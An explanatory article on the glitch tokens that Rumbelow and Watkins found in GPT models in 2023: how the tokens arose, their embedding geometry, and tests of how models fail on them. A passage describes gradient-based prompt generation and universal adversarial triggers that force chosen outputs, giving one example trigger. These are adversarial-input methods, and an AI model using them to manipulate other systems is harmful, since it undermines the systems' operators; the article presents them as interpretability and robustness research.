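# SolidGoldMagikarp and the glitch tokens of GPT models: Rumbelow and Watkins's 2023 discovery

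## How the strange tokens were found

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a set of odd character strings that OpenAI's GPT language models could not repeat. They were working at SERI-MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI alignment research, and published the finding on 5 February in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of the strings, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

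*SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave technical details the next day, 6 February, and a third post on 14 February covered where the strings had come from. By then readers were calling the strings glitch tokens, though Rumbelow and Watkins mostly said "weird tokens". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) later defined a glitch token by its cause, as an entry in a model's vocabulary that was nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. Rumbelow and Watkins had no such definition to search with and came across the strings through geometry.

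### Tokens, embeddings and the centroid

Before a GPT model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other runs of characters. The model reads and writes each token as a single item, not as a series of letters. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, an openly released model from the research group EleutherAI, share one vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A word with a space in front of it and the same word without one are usually different tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, is a single token, number 43453. If the space is missing, the tokenizer cuts the same letters into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp".

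OpenAI built this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, a procedure that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. In a text consisting of the words "gold", "golden" and "old", every letter starts as its own token. The pairs o+l and l+d both occur three times, more than any other, so the procedure has to break a tie. If it picks o+l, it adds "ol" to the vocabulary. The most common pair is then "ol" followed by d, which becomes "old". Next, g followed by "old", which occurs twice, becomes "gold". The token "ol" stays in the vocabulary, although it no longer appears in the tokenized text.

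OpenAI's version started from the 256 possible bytes, made 50,000 merges and added one marker for the end of a document, which gives 50,257 tokens. Nobody picked them by hand, and long machine-made strings got in alongside ordinary words. The tokens are numbered in the order of the merges, so the list shows how a string grew. For example, "reportprint" is number 30897, "embedreportprint" is 30898 and "cloneembedreportprint" is 30899. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, Rumbelow and Watkins noted a similar pattern in garbled text. The character pair "ÃÂ" has tokens of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, each after the first made of two copies of the one before.

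Inside the model a token is a list of numbers, its embedding: 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in GPT-J. An embedding is therefore a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training moves the points around, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up near each other. At the output end the model produces a vector h and scores every token t by the dot product of h with that token's unembedding vector u_t. The scores become probabilities for the next token:

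p(t) = exp(h·u_t) / Σ_s exp(h·u_s), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, while GPT-J uses separate tables. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* explains that sharing a table, called "tied weights", saves parameters.

The centroid is the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. No token has to be at that point, and one would not expect any to be very close to it.

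### Prompt generation

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the broken tokens while developing a method for studying language models. The method, which they called prompt generation, fixes an output and searches for the input that makes the model most likely to produce it. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. A researcher starts with a random picture, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the score for, say, "goldfish", shifts every pixel slightly to raise that score, and repeats. This is gradient descent applied to the input, and the final picture shows what the network has learned to count as a goldfish. If the picture showed only water, the network would have learned to detect the places where goldfish live. Rumbelow and Watkins wanted the same kind of check for text, and also hoped to use the method to draw out a model's knowledge and find adversarial inputs.

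The method is harder to apply to text because tokens are discrete. A pixel can be made slightly redder, but a token such as " girl" can't be changed by a small amount. Embeddings vary continuously, so the search adjusted a row of input vectors x_1 … x_n to raise p(target | x_1 … x_n). Most of the embedding space corresponds to no token, so an unconstrained search soon arrives at vectors that produce the target but don't form a prompt anyone could type. To prevent this, the search used regularisation, a penalty for straying from the region of real tokens, along with steps that forced the vectors back towards legal embeddings during the search. The resulting prompts did not read like sentences, since nothing in the objective rewarded that. A LessWrong reader who built a variant of the method found that changing a few tokens in a paragraph about COVID was enough to force a chosen output fairly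 reliably.

Another reader pointed out a precedent. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text accompanies them. Their search returns to real tokens at every step. It starts from filler such as "the the the" and computes the gradient of the loss L at each trigger embedding e. It then looks for the vocabulary entry e′ that minimises

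(e′ − e)·∇L,

a straight-line estimate of how the swap would change the loss. That takes one dot product per vocabulary entry, so the whole vocabulary is cheap to check. The best few candidates for each position go through a test on actual examples, and the cycle repeats. It worked well. The words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a trigger made for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter one.

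Prompt generation was less new than the post made it sound. A commenter brought up a 2019 paper and thought it did the same thing as the post. That is true only of the prompt search. As a second reader objected, the paper has no tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

### From clusters to the centroid

A search that moves through embedding space depends on neighbouring points having related meanings. Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means clustering on the token embeddings and found that this holds. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres at random, assigns each token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Many of the clusters made sense to human readers, and many reappeared when the algorithm started from different random centres.

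To see what a cluster was about, the pair looked up the token closest to its centre, expecting a typical member. Across many clusters and repeated runs, they kept finding the same handful of strings: control characters, " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". None had any visible connection with the clusters. These tokens mostly did not even belong to the clusters whose centres they were closest to, but tended to gather in a few clusters of their own.

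A token outside a cluster can be closer to the cluster's centre than any of its members are. Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively attributed this at the time to the nature of 768-dimensional space, but a little arithmetic helps explain it. Let m be the distance from the overall centroid to a cluster's centre, and s the root-mean-square distance of the cluster's members from that centre. The members' mean squared distance from the centroid is then exactly m² + s², which is about 1 in GPT-J because almost every token lies about 1 from the centroid. A stray token at the centroid is m away from the cluster's centre, while a typical member is s away, so the stray token is closer whenever m² is less than one half. In so many dimensions, few members are much closer than the typical one, so a cluster has to be quite tight before one of its own members is nearest to its centre. The stray token itself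 is assigned to the cluster whose centre lies closest to the centroid, which fits the way the odd strings grouped together.

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd tokens were those with the shortest embeddings (the smallest norm), which are closest to the origin of the space rather than to the centroid. This was wrong. In GPT-J, the origin and the centroid are 1.718 apart, according to *Mapping the semantic void*, a December 2023 post on the model's geometry. The same post gives token lengths of roughly 1.74 to 2.24, so no token in GPT-J is near the origin. The guess had some basis, since a token 0.063 from the centroid can have a length of at most 1.781, which is short for GPT-J. But in GPT-2 small, the most common tokens also tend to have short embeddings, so shortness alone does not pick out the strange ones.

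The revised guess was that many of the odd tokens were among those nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. This held for GPT-2 small and for GPT-J, and then failed, in an interesting way, for GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins published the distances for all three:

| Model | Average distance from the centroid | Nearest token | Farthest token | Where the glitch tokens tend to lie |
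|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.391 | " externalToEVA", 1.531 | "SPONSORED", 5.569 | close to the centroid |
| GPT-J | 1.003 | " attRot", 0.062 | a character fragment, 1.309 | close to the centroid |
| GPT2-xl | 1.838 | "'re", 1.099 | "rawdownload", 3.340 | at the far edge |

Each model has its own scale, so the distances make sense only within a row.

The pattern is clearest in GPT-J, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the centroid, about sixteen times closer than the average token. Leaving out the dummy tokens that pad GPT-J's vocabulary, the 28 nearest tokens all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from the centroid, and they include "GoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "StreamerBot" and " RandomRedditor". Most tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. That narrow range is unremarkable because, as commenters on *Mapping the semantic void* pointed out, random points in a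 high-dimensional space all lie at nearly the same distance from any given spot. For independent Gaussian coordinates in 4,096 dimensions, the spread is only about 1% of the average distance. Real embeddings spread more than that, but 0.063 is still far below their usual range.

The pattern is weaker in GPT-2 small, where the nearest tokens are at a little under half the average distance from the centroid. Several strings that Rumbelow and Watkins listed as glitch tokens are among the farthest from it: "soDeliveryDate" at 5.41, "inventoryQuantity" at 5.23, and "natureconservancy" at 5.12. Closeness to the centroid doesn't work as a test for glitch tokens in GPT-J either. *Mapping the semantic void* counts about 1,000 unusually close tokens there, several times the 141 on the published list of glitch tokens, and notes that some glitch tokens are not close at all.

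In GPT2-xl, the strange tokens are far from the centroid, at a distance of about 3.3 against an average of 1.84. They include "rawdownload", "embedreportprint", " RandomRedditor", " TheNitrome" and many control characters. The tokens closest to the centroid are some of the most ordinary in English, such as "'re", " It" and " That". The strange tokens are again packed into a thin band, with the twenty farthest tokens all between 3.321 and 3.340. Across models, many of these tokens lie at nearly the same unusual distance from the centroid, whether that distance is above or below the average. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that training had hardly moved them from their random starting positions.

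When Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest neighbours of particular tokens, this time measuring by angle, the glitch tokens kept turning up for almost any token they tried. A commenter, justin_dan, identified this as hubness. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points, called hubs, become near neighbours of a great many others, and under certain assumptions the hubs are the points near the centroid. Another commenter passed on a colleague's view that hubness fully explained the finding and that the fuss was overdone. The colleague's example came from music retrieval, where researchers had puzzled over a Joni Mitchell song that their system kept returning for no good reason. Hubness does explain why the same strings appeared beside cluster after cluster, but not why those particular strings were near the centroid or why a model should fail to repeat them.

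The embedding measurements also come from different models than the most bizarre answers. The measurements were made on GPT-2 and GPT-J, while the answers came from ChatGPT and davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. A shared vocabulary connects the two groups. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings in February 2023, and that December *Mapping the semantic void* still saw no sign that it would. One LessWrong commenter argued that the clustering was a by-product of GPT-2's use of the same embeddings for input and output, and would not generalise to GPT-3, which the commenter believed kept them separate. GPT-J counts against that argument because it also keeps them separate and has the tightest clump of the three models measured, but nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-3 directly.

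Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the tokens' strange behavior by accident. Curious about the strings, they searched Google for some of them, found nothing substantial, and asked ChatGPT instead.

### Earlier sightings

Adam Scherlis had already described the clump in December 2021, while working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. His notes on the weights of GPT-2 small appeared online in 2022, and a LessWrong commenter quoted them under the February post. Scherlis had tried removing all of GPT-2's internal layers, so that the model multiplied its embedding table by itself. Each token should then give its highest score to itself, and nearly all did. The exceptions were tokens whose embedding u pointed in almost the same direction as a longer embedding v. The token for v outscores the token for u when u·v exceeds u·u, which happens when |v| cos θ is greater than |u|, where θ is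 the angle between them. Many of the short embeddings in these pairs had nearly identical lengths, and they formed a clump on a scatterplot. Scherlis called it a "crowded spot in embedding space" and guessed that it was a kind of wastebasket for tokens that were not useful to the model.

That was more than a year before Rumbelow and Watkins, and Scherlis had even picked out some of the same strings, including "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "natureconservancy". But the notes contain no examples of the misbehaviour. Scherlis gave a few of the strings to GPT-3 as text to continue, rather than asking it to repeat them as Rumbelow and Watkins later did, and it continued them sensibly. For example, it continued "natureconservancy" into a working web address for a photograph.

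A Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, three days before the LessWrong post, had already suggested trying to get GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", its writer's favourite token, as a "fun exercise". The writer had been using such tokens to tell related models apart, since ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 answered "distribute" while text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". Rumbelow and Watkins date their own discovery to mid-January, so they may have found the tokens first even though the thread was published earlier. The thread credits the token to another user, @nabla_theta, but doesn't say when that user noticed it.

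## Testing what models do with the tokens

" SolidGoldMagikarp" was one of several strings that ChatGPT consistently replaced with something unrelated. It gave "182" for " TheNitromeFan", "reception" for " guiActiveUn" and "Followers" for " Smartstocks". A couple of weeks later, its answer for " Smartstocks" had changed to "406", and by 5 February it printed an opening quotation mark and stopped. Most of the strange strings made it stop this way. A LessWrong commenter suggested that ChatGPT was producing an end-of-document marker in place of the string, which would end the reply there.

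ChatGPT was hard to experiment on because OpenAI kept changing it and gave users no control over its temperature. Temperature is a number T that divides every token's score before the scores become probabilities, so p(t) is proportional to exp(h·u_t / T). A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. They assumed a model trained to follow instructions would be able to follow one this simple.

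### The sweep

Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve versions of the request to repeat a token, such as "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?" and "Please repeat the string '…' back to me." Some versions differed only in using double instead of single quotation marks, and even that often changed the answer completely.

To find every affected token, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 into prompts of this kind and ran them through davinci-instruct-beta. They used pattern matching that ignored capitals and quotation marks to remove the tokens the model had repeated, which left a few thousand candidates. They then gave ChatGPT the candidates in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. That left 374 tokens, less than 1% of the vocabulary. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused".

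The "merely confused" tokens are often pieces of familiar words that rarely stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It was easy to get ChatGPT to write these fragments in other contexts, but very hard to get it to write them alone. "Sovereignty" is a sensible guess at what someone typing "ignty" might have meant, unlike "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

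The boundary is fuzzy, as Rumbelow and Watkins admitted. Two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", are on both of their published lists. They were among eight that the pair added to the original 133 after publication. The sweep had missed the other six, including "uyomi" and " TAMADRA", which are not among the 374. It dropped a token as soon as either model repeated it, even if the same model would have failed with a different wording. One doubtful inclusion is "天", an ordinary Chinese character meaning sky, which one reader got ChatGPT to repeat and define without difficulty.

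The basic test is still in use. Willison (2025), in *26th January 2025*, describes someone applying it to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by instructing them to repeat the requested string and nothing else. The models treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji in some cases and as a mathematical expression in others.

### What came back

Davinci-instruct-beta's failures were more varied than ChatGPT's. Rumbelow and Watkins sorted them into overlapping kinds:

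| Kind of answer | String in the prompt | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | many strings | "I can't hear you." |
| A different word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| A different glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Odd or ominous humour | "MpServer" | "We are not amused." |
| Spelling out | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
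| Pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" |
| Security notice | several strings | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Religious theme | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |

Some wrong answers resembled the original string. "InstoreAndOnline" produced "Institute" and "Instruction", and " Skydragon" produced "Dragons". Many glitch tokens contain shorter ones, and ChatGPT sometimes repeated a long string correctly up to the first part it could not produce. Davinci-instruct-beta similarly turned " TPPStreamerBot" into "TPP practition", getting "TPP" right but following it with " practition", another glitch token.

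A model could produce a glitch token when asked for a different one, yet fail to produce it when asked directly. For example, davinci-instruct-beta answered a prompt containing "龍喚士" with " Dragonbound", but answered all twelve requests for " Dragonbound" with "Deity". One reader pointed out that output text doesn't show which tokens a model used, so the model could have written " Skydragon" as several ordinary tokens. That can't explain every case, since another reader saw text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, produce "ゼウス" (Zeus) as a single token.

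The most common unrelated token in the completions was " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models repeat normally. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 133 tokens in twelve wordings, often several times each, and estimated that about 15% of the many thousands of completions contained it. Asked for "GoldMagikarp", davinci-instruct-beta could reply "You said ' newcom'". The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, but much less often. A reader suggested that text-processing software had produced these fragments by cutting longer words short. That might explain how they became tokens, but not why they kept appearing in answers about other strings. GPT-2 and GPT-J never produced " newcom" in this way, so the cause seems specific to GPT-3.

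### Copying from examples

GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never repeated a glitch token on request, which means little because nobody had trained them to follow instructions. They usually produced bland apologies, though GPT2-xl occasionally declared itself a god or a dragon. Rumbelow and Watkins gave these models a fairer test, known as three-shot prompting, in which three worked examples come before the item of interest. The prompt showed 'Turntable' > 'Turntable', then the same pattern with " expectation" and "215", and finally a glitch token followed by an arrow. A model only had to continue the pattern. They tried this with 85 glitch tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

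| Model | Glitch tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The models copied nearly all of the nonsense strings, though most had presumably never appeared in their training data. Unfamiliar text therefore does not explain the failures on glitch tokens. The tokenizer splits a random string into small pieces that did appear in training, but it keeps a glitch token as one piece.

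GPT2-xl did much better on the glitch tokens than GPT-J, even though GPT-J is much bigger. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, since GPT2-xl is the model in which the glitch tokens lie far from it. A commenter suggested instead that GPT-J did worse because it has separate input and output embeddings. But GPT-2 small uses one table for both, like GPT2-xl, and scored no better than GPT-J. The centroid explanation fits all three results, though three models are too few to test it.

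### Quotation marks, rounding and noise

A small change in how someone types a request can remove the glitch token from it. "rawdownload" is a single token, number 30905, only when no space comes directly before it. In an unquoted request, the tokenizer splits " rawdownload", with its leading space, into two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated the string correctly. When the string was in quotation marks, it was a single token, and ChatGPT answered "LL". The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" includes its leading space, so a quoted request for it needs a space inside the quotation marks.

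The model text-davinci-003 also failed on "SolidGoldMagikarp" without the leading space, turning it into "solid sectarian". One reader thought this meant tokenization couldn't fully explain the failures, but it is probably the same problem. The model repeated "Solid" and failed on the rest, "GoldMagikarp", which is also a glitch token.

ChatGPT also sometimes answered as if the glitch token weren't in the prompt. Asked to repeat a line about a Mechdragon from New Orleans, it wrote about "a person from New Orleans". When a reader asked in Japanese who Zeus was, using the glitch token "ゼウス", it replied that it was ChatGPT. Without the name, the question is "who is?", which in Japanese can mean "who are you?", and the reply fits that question.

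At temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta could give different answers to the same prompt, when it should have given only one. The request for "StreamerBot" that produced "You're a jerk" often produced an evasion on the next try. The token " guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins blamed floating-point error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a long sum can come out slightly differently if the hardware adds the terms in another order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. They guessed that glitch tokens leave a model so uncertain that near-ties are common.

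Lawrence Chan replied in the comments that the variation also occurs on ordinary prompts, with the probability of a likely token shifting by about 1% between calls. Chan attributed this to OpenAI's use of low-precision arithmetic. Another commenter objected that low precision alone should give the same imprecise number every time, so something in the hardware or software must also differ between calls. Either way, the system already varied on ordinary prompts, and glitch tokens at most made that variation easier to see.

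This limits what anyone can conclude from a single completion. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times, and the first post reported the more extraordinary results. Apart from the estimate for " newcom", the two posts don't report how often each kind of answer occurred, so the insults, though real, may have been rare.

Readers also credited the tokens with meaning that came from their own prompts. One reader gave text-davinci-003 the list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in it. The model wrote "I am a powerful being" and went on about distributing its code across the universe. After someone suggested trying random strings as a control, the reader left the list out entirely, and the model still wrote "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

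### Using the errors to identify models

The errors were still consistent enough to be useful. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, janus and jdp (2023) used them to work out which OpenAI models descended from which. OpenAI made its instruction-following models by training base models further. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the embeddings of glitch tokens stay close to their random starting positions. If so, models with the same starting point should make more similar mistakes than unrelated models do.

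They asked each instruction-following model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted a token that it strongly favoured in its reply. They then gave five base models the same prompt and checked the probability each assigned to that token.

| Instruction-following model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
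| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e", 23% | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% |

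The results for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are convincing. code-davinci-002 was already known to be their base model, and it gives the favoured tokens hundreds of times more probability than any other base model does. Its output varies between "disperse" and "distribute", while each model derived from it consistently favours one. The match for curie is almost as clear.

The matches for ada and babbage are much weaker. babbage gives "An" about 2.5 times the probability that the next base model does, but its lead is just as large on "inc", the token for text-davinci-001, where janus and jdp saw no match, so a lead of that size can evidently arise by chance. Some prompts also included the beginning of an answer, such as "The word is", while others did not. janus and jdp reported similar results from other glitch tokens but showed only this one. They found no base model for davinci-instruct-beta,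 the source of most of the strange answers.

jdp had a larger aim, which was to catch a model developing dangerous goals early in training, from the way it handles unfamiliar inputs, and to stop the run. One commenter doubted that these results helped much. The fingerprint separates models by accidents of their random starting points, while jdp's plan needs a test that ignores such accidents and responds only to differences that matter. Another asked for error rates measured on models of known origin.

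The broader idea of identifying models has better support. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models can be told apart by their outputs even when trained on exactly the same data. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues) deliberately adds a fingerprint by fine-tuning a model to give chosen outputs for under-trained tokens, so that its owner can recognise it later.

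### The " petertodd" posts

Watkins spent the most time on " petertodd", a Bitcoin developer's name written as one word. Davinci-instruct-beta had responded to the standard prompts with odd spellings, such as "N-U-T-M-A-N". On a whim, Watkins made one of the prompts less polite by adding "immediately!" The model output "nothing is fair in this world of madness!", spelled out in capital letters with hyphens between them. The same change produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token.

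In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) moved from single answers to repeated sampling, typically generating 250 completions of a prompt at temperature 0.7. He compared the base model davinci with davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. When asked to name the character most closely related to " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta tended to name villains. From the Bible it named Satan 75 times in 250 and Judas 22 times, and from *Doctor Who* it named the Master 151 times. But its top three Hindu deities were Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, and text-davinci-003 tended to name figures such as Melchizedek and C-3PO.

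The best evidence that the token itself mattered comes from Watkins's two controls, which were "petertogg", a made-up lookalike, and " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the name of another Bitcoin developer. When text-davinci-003 had to say what results from crossing " petertodd" with language, about 35% of completions mentioned AI, against 4% for "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell". When the prompt asked about letting it steer human civilisation, the figures were almost 60% for " petertodd" and about 4% for each control. These gaps are too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. They show that text-davinci-003 connected this particular string with AI, but not that it had a stable idea of who or what " petertodd" was.

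The model often left out the name. Watkins gave text-davinci-003 a conversation in which an assistant had already agreed to write a poem about " petertodd", and had the model continue it 2,000 times. It produced 1,042 poems that mentioned " Leilan", a character from a mobile game and also a glitch token, and only 12 that mentioned " petertodd" (0.6%, not the 6% printed in the post). All three models described Leilan as a goddess, and text-davinci-003 did so most consistently, using that word in 93% of 500 completions. When Watkins put both names in one prompt, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta tended to make them opposing deities, while text-davinci-003 often made them allies.

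At temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta linked " petertodd" with the anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 linked it with the hero. Watkins thought that training on human feedback had reversed the association. This is hard to establish by comparing these models, because text-davinci-003 was built on code-davinci-002, not on davinci, and the two base models may already have differed before that training.

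The wording of the prompts raises more doubt than the sample size. Watkins reported that putting quotation marks around " petertodd" in the poem prompt gave significantly different results. Many of the most dramatic texts came from prompts that already called " petertodd" a deity or an entity, or that reused lines from earlier completions. One reader thought the output was basically random. Another proposed that the token's embedding happened to point in a direction like "antagonist minus protagonist", a meaning that has no word of its own. Testing that would require feeding chosen vectors into GPT-3, which OpenAI's interface did not allow. Watkins replied that GPT-J, where such a test is possible, didn't seem to have the same associations.

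OpenAI then withdrew the models. A user of its developer forum quoted the company's notice in *Old models are already gone :(, it said January 4th!*. The notice gave 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for models including davinci and text-davinci-003. Watkins published a follow-up, *‘ petertodd’'s last stand*, on 22 January. The saved completions remain, but nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the prompts on those models. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index lists a December 2024 study by Watkins of the " petertodd" and " Leilan" pairing in GPT-2 and GPT-J, models that anyone can still download and run.

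## Where the strings came from and why models fail on them

Readers traced " SolidGoldMagikarp" within days of the first post. One of them found the name on GitHub, in a list with TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida. All five are Reddit users whose names match glitch tokens. The list belonged to a bot that updates the "Hall of Counters", the leaderboard of the Reddit community r/counting.

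Members of r/counting count upwards by ones in comments, and one thread had reached about 3,723,000. The most active members have posted tens or even hundreds of thousands of these comments. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* identifies the leader as davidjl123, with 163,477 posts. The token is " davidjl", without the digits, because OpenAI's tokenizer does not merge letters with digits. GPT-4, a later model, misread it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

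One reader suggested that the usernames became tokens because they appeared so often in the Reddit data used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI would then have filtered out comments with no real text before training the model, which removed most of the usernames and left the model few examples to learn from.

ChatGPT's mistakes fit the r/counting origin. Its answers for " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" included numbers, and the reader who had found the list noticed that ChatGPT sometimes mistook the counters' usernames for numbers. On r/counting, a username nearly always appears next to a number. A model that was never trained on these tokens could not have learned that connection, so if the numbers are not a coincidence, ChatGPT's training data did include some r/counting text.

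### Games, shops and Bitcoin

Rumbelow and Watkins traced most of the other strings by searching the web, with help from readers. Much of what they found was text that software had generated:

| Source | Some of the tokens | Where the strings appear |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game | " Leilan", " Mechdragon", "龍喚士" ("dragon caller") | the game's websites |
| Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game | " guiActiveUn", " externalToEVA", "srfN" | saved games and add-ons |
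| Minecraft | "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer" | log files |
| Online shops | "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip", "inventoryQuantity" | the code behind product pages |
| Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that online viewers played together | " TPPStreamerBot" | automatic posts on Reddit |

Three nested tokens make up "サーティワン", Japanese for "thirty-one". They apparently come from a Puzzle & Dragons dungeon that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins sponsored in Japan and that included puns on its 31 flavours.

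The maker of TPPStreamerBot joined the discussion and explained that the bot copied the streamer's chat messages to a live feed on Reddit. The maker had earlier typed an unrelated username into Talk to Transformer, a website that ran GPT-2, and the model continued with "/u/TPPStreamerBot" and text in the format of the bot's posts. GPT-2 had evidently been trained on some of those posts, even though the bot's name later appeared on the list of glitch tokens.

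Gregory Maxwell, the Bitcoin developer whom " gmaxwell" refers to, also commented. He and Peter Todd had been harassed and defamed on Reddit. Maxwell guessed that this material had gone into the tokenizer's data, that someone at OpenAI had then noticed a model defaming the two men, and that OpenAI had removed text mentioning them. Replies challenged this theory. It would explain only two of the more than 130 strings, and no one would have had a similar reason to remove "srfN" or "quickShip". GPT-3's responses to " petertodd" also often mentioned Bitcoin and online controversy, so any such filter must have let some text through.

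### What OpenWebText showed

Web searches find where a string appears today, but it may have entered the tokenizer's training data from a different source. Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, instead searched OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText, the unpublished dataset on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

The search changed several earlier attributions. Rumbelow and Watkins had credited "natureconservancy" to the Nature Conservancy of Canada, whose address is natureconservancy.ca, and had not found "assetsadobe" anywhere online. Lao Mein concluded that both came from nature.org, the American organisation's site. A reader had guessed that "EStreamFrame" came from a bicycle-frame shop, but Lao Mein traced it to a Python code library. The long runs of "ÃÂ" came from archive.org, where one page contained 200,000 characters of them.

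Token numbers helped with this work because byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent pairs first, so strings that always occur together, and therefore equally often, get nearby numbers. For example, "natureconservancy" is number 41380 and "assetsadobe" is 41382. Nearby numbers are only a clue, since unrelated strings can happen to be equally common.

The same numbering also shows leftovers of the merging process, like "ol" in the "gold" example. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. If "Fan" follows " TheNitrome" nearly every time, the longer string is about as frequent as the shorter one, so the procedure merges it next. The model would then hardly ever receive " TheNitrome" on its own. "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" are leftovers of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" in the same way.

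Rumbelow and Watkins had expected " practition" to remain a mystery, but Lao Mein showed that it too is a leftover. Its token number is 17629, while " practitioners" is 24068 and " practitioner" is 32110. Once those two words had their own tokens, little remained for " practition" except misspellings, broken lines and forms such as "practitioning". Lao Mein found only 13 examples in OpenWebText. Because these numbers are thousands apart, a search for tokens with close numbers would have missed it. Some leftovers, such as "ortunately", glitch, but the more frequent " volunte" does not.

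" SolidGoldMagikarp" also has a gap, since it was created 1,251 merges after "GoldMagikarp", which is number 42202. A simple explanation is that the name occurred both with and without a space in front. Both forms count towards "GoldMagikarp", but only the form with the space counts towards " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the longer token is rarer. Lao Mein suggested instead that the procedure read only part of the user's posts at first and more later, but standard byte-pair encoding doesn't work that way, because it counts pairs across the whole text before each merge.

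Lao Mein found no source for "?????-" and "?????-?????-". Unlike almost all the others, these two made GPT-2 produce odd text even when they were the entire prompt.

### Did the tokenizer see different text?

The usual explanation is that these strings were common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's training text. Land and Bartolo describe the cause as a "disconnect between tokenizer creation and model training". There is little dispute about this for GPT-3 and GPT-J, which use the vocabulary OpenAI made for GPT-2 but were trained on different collections of text. It is still unclear whether the mismatch already existed for GPT-2.

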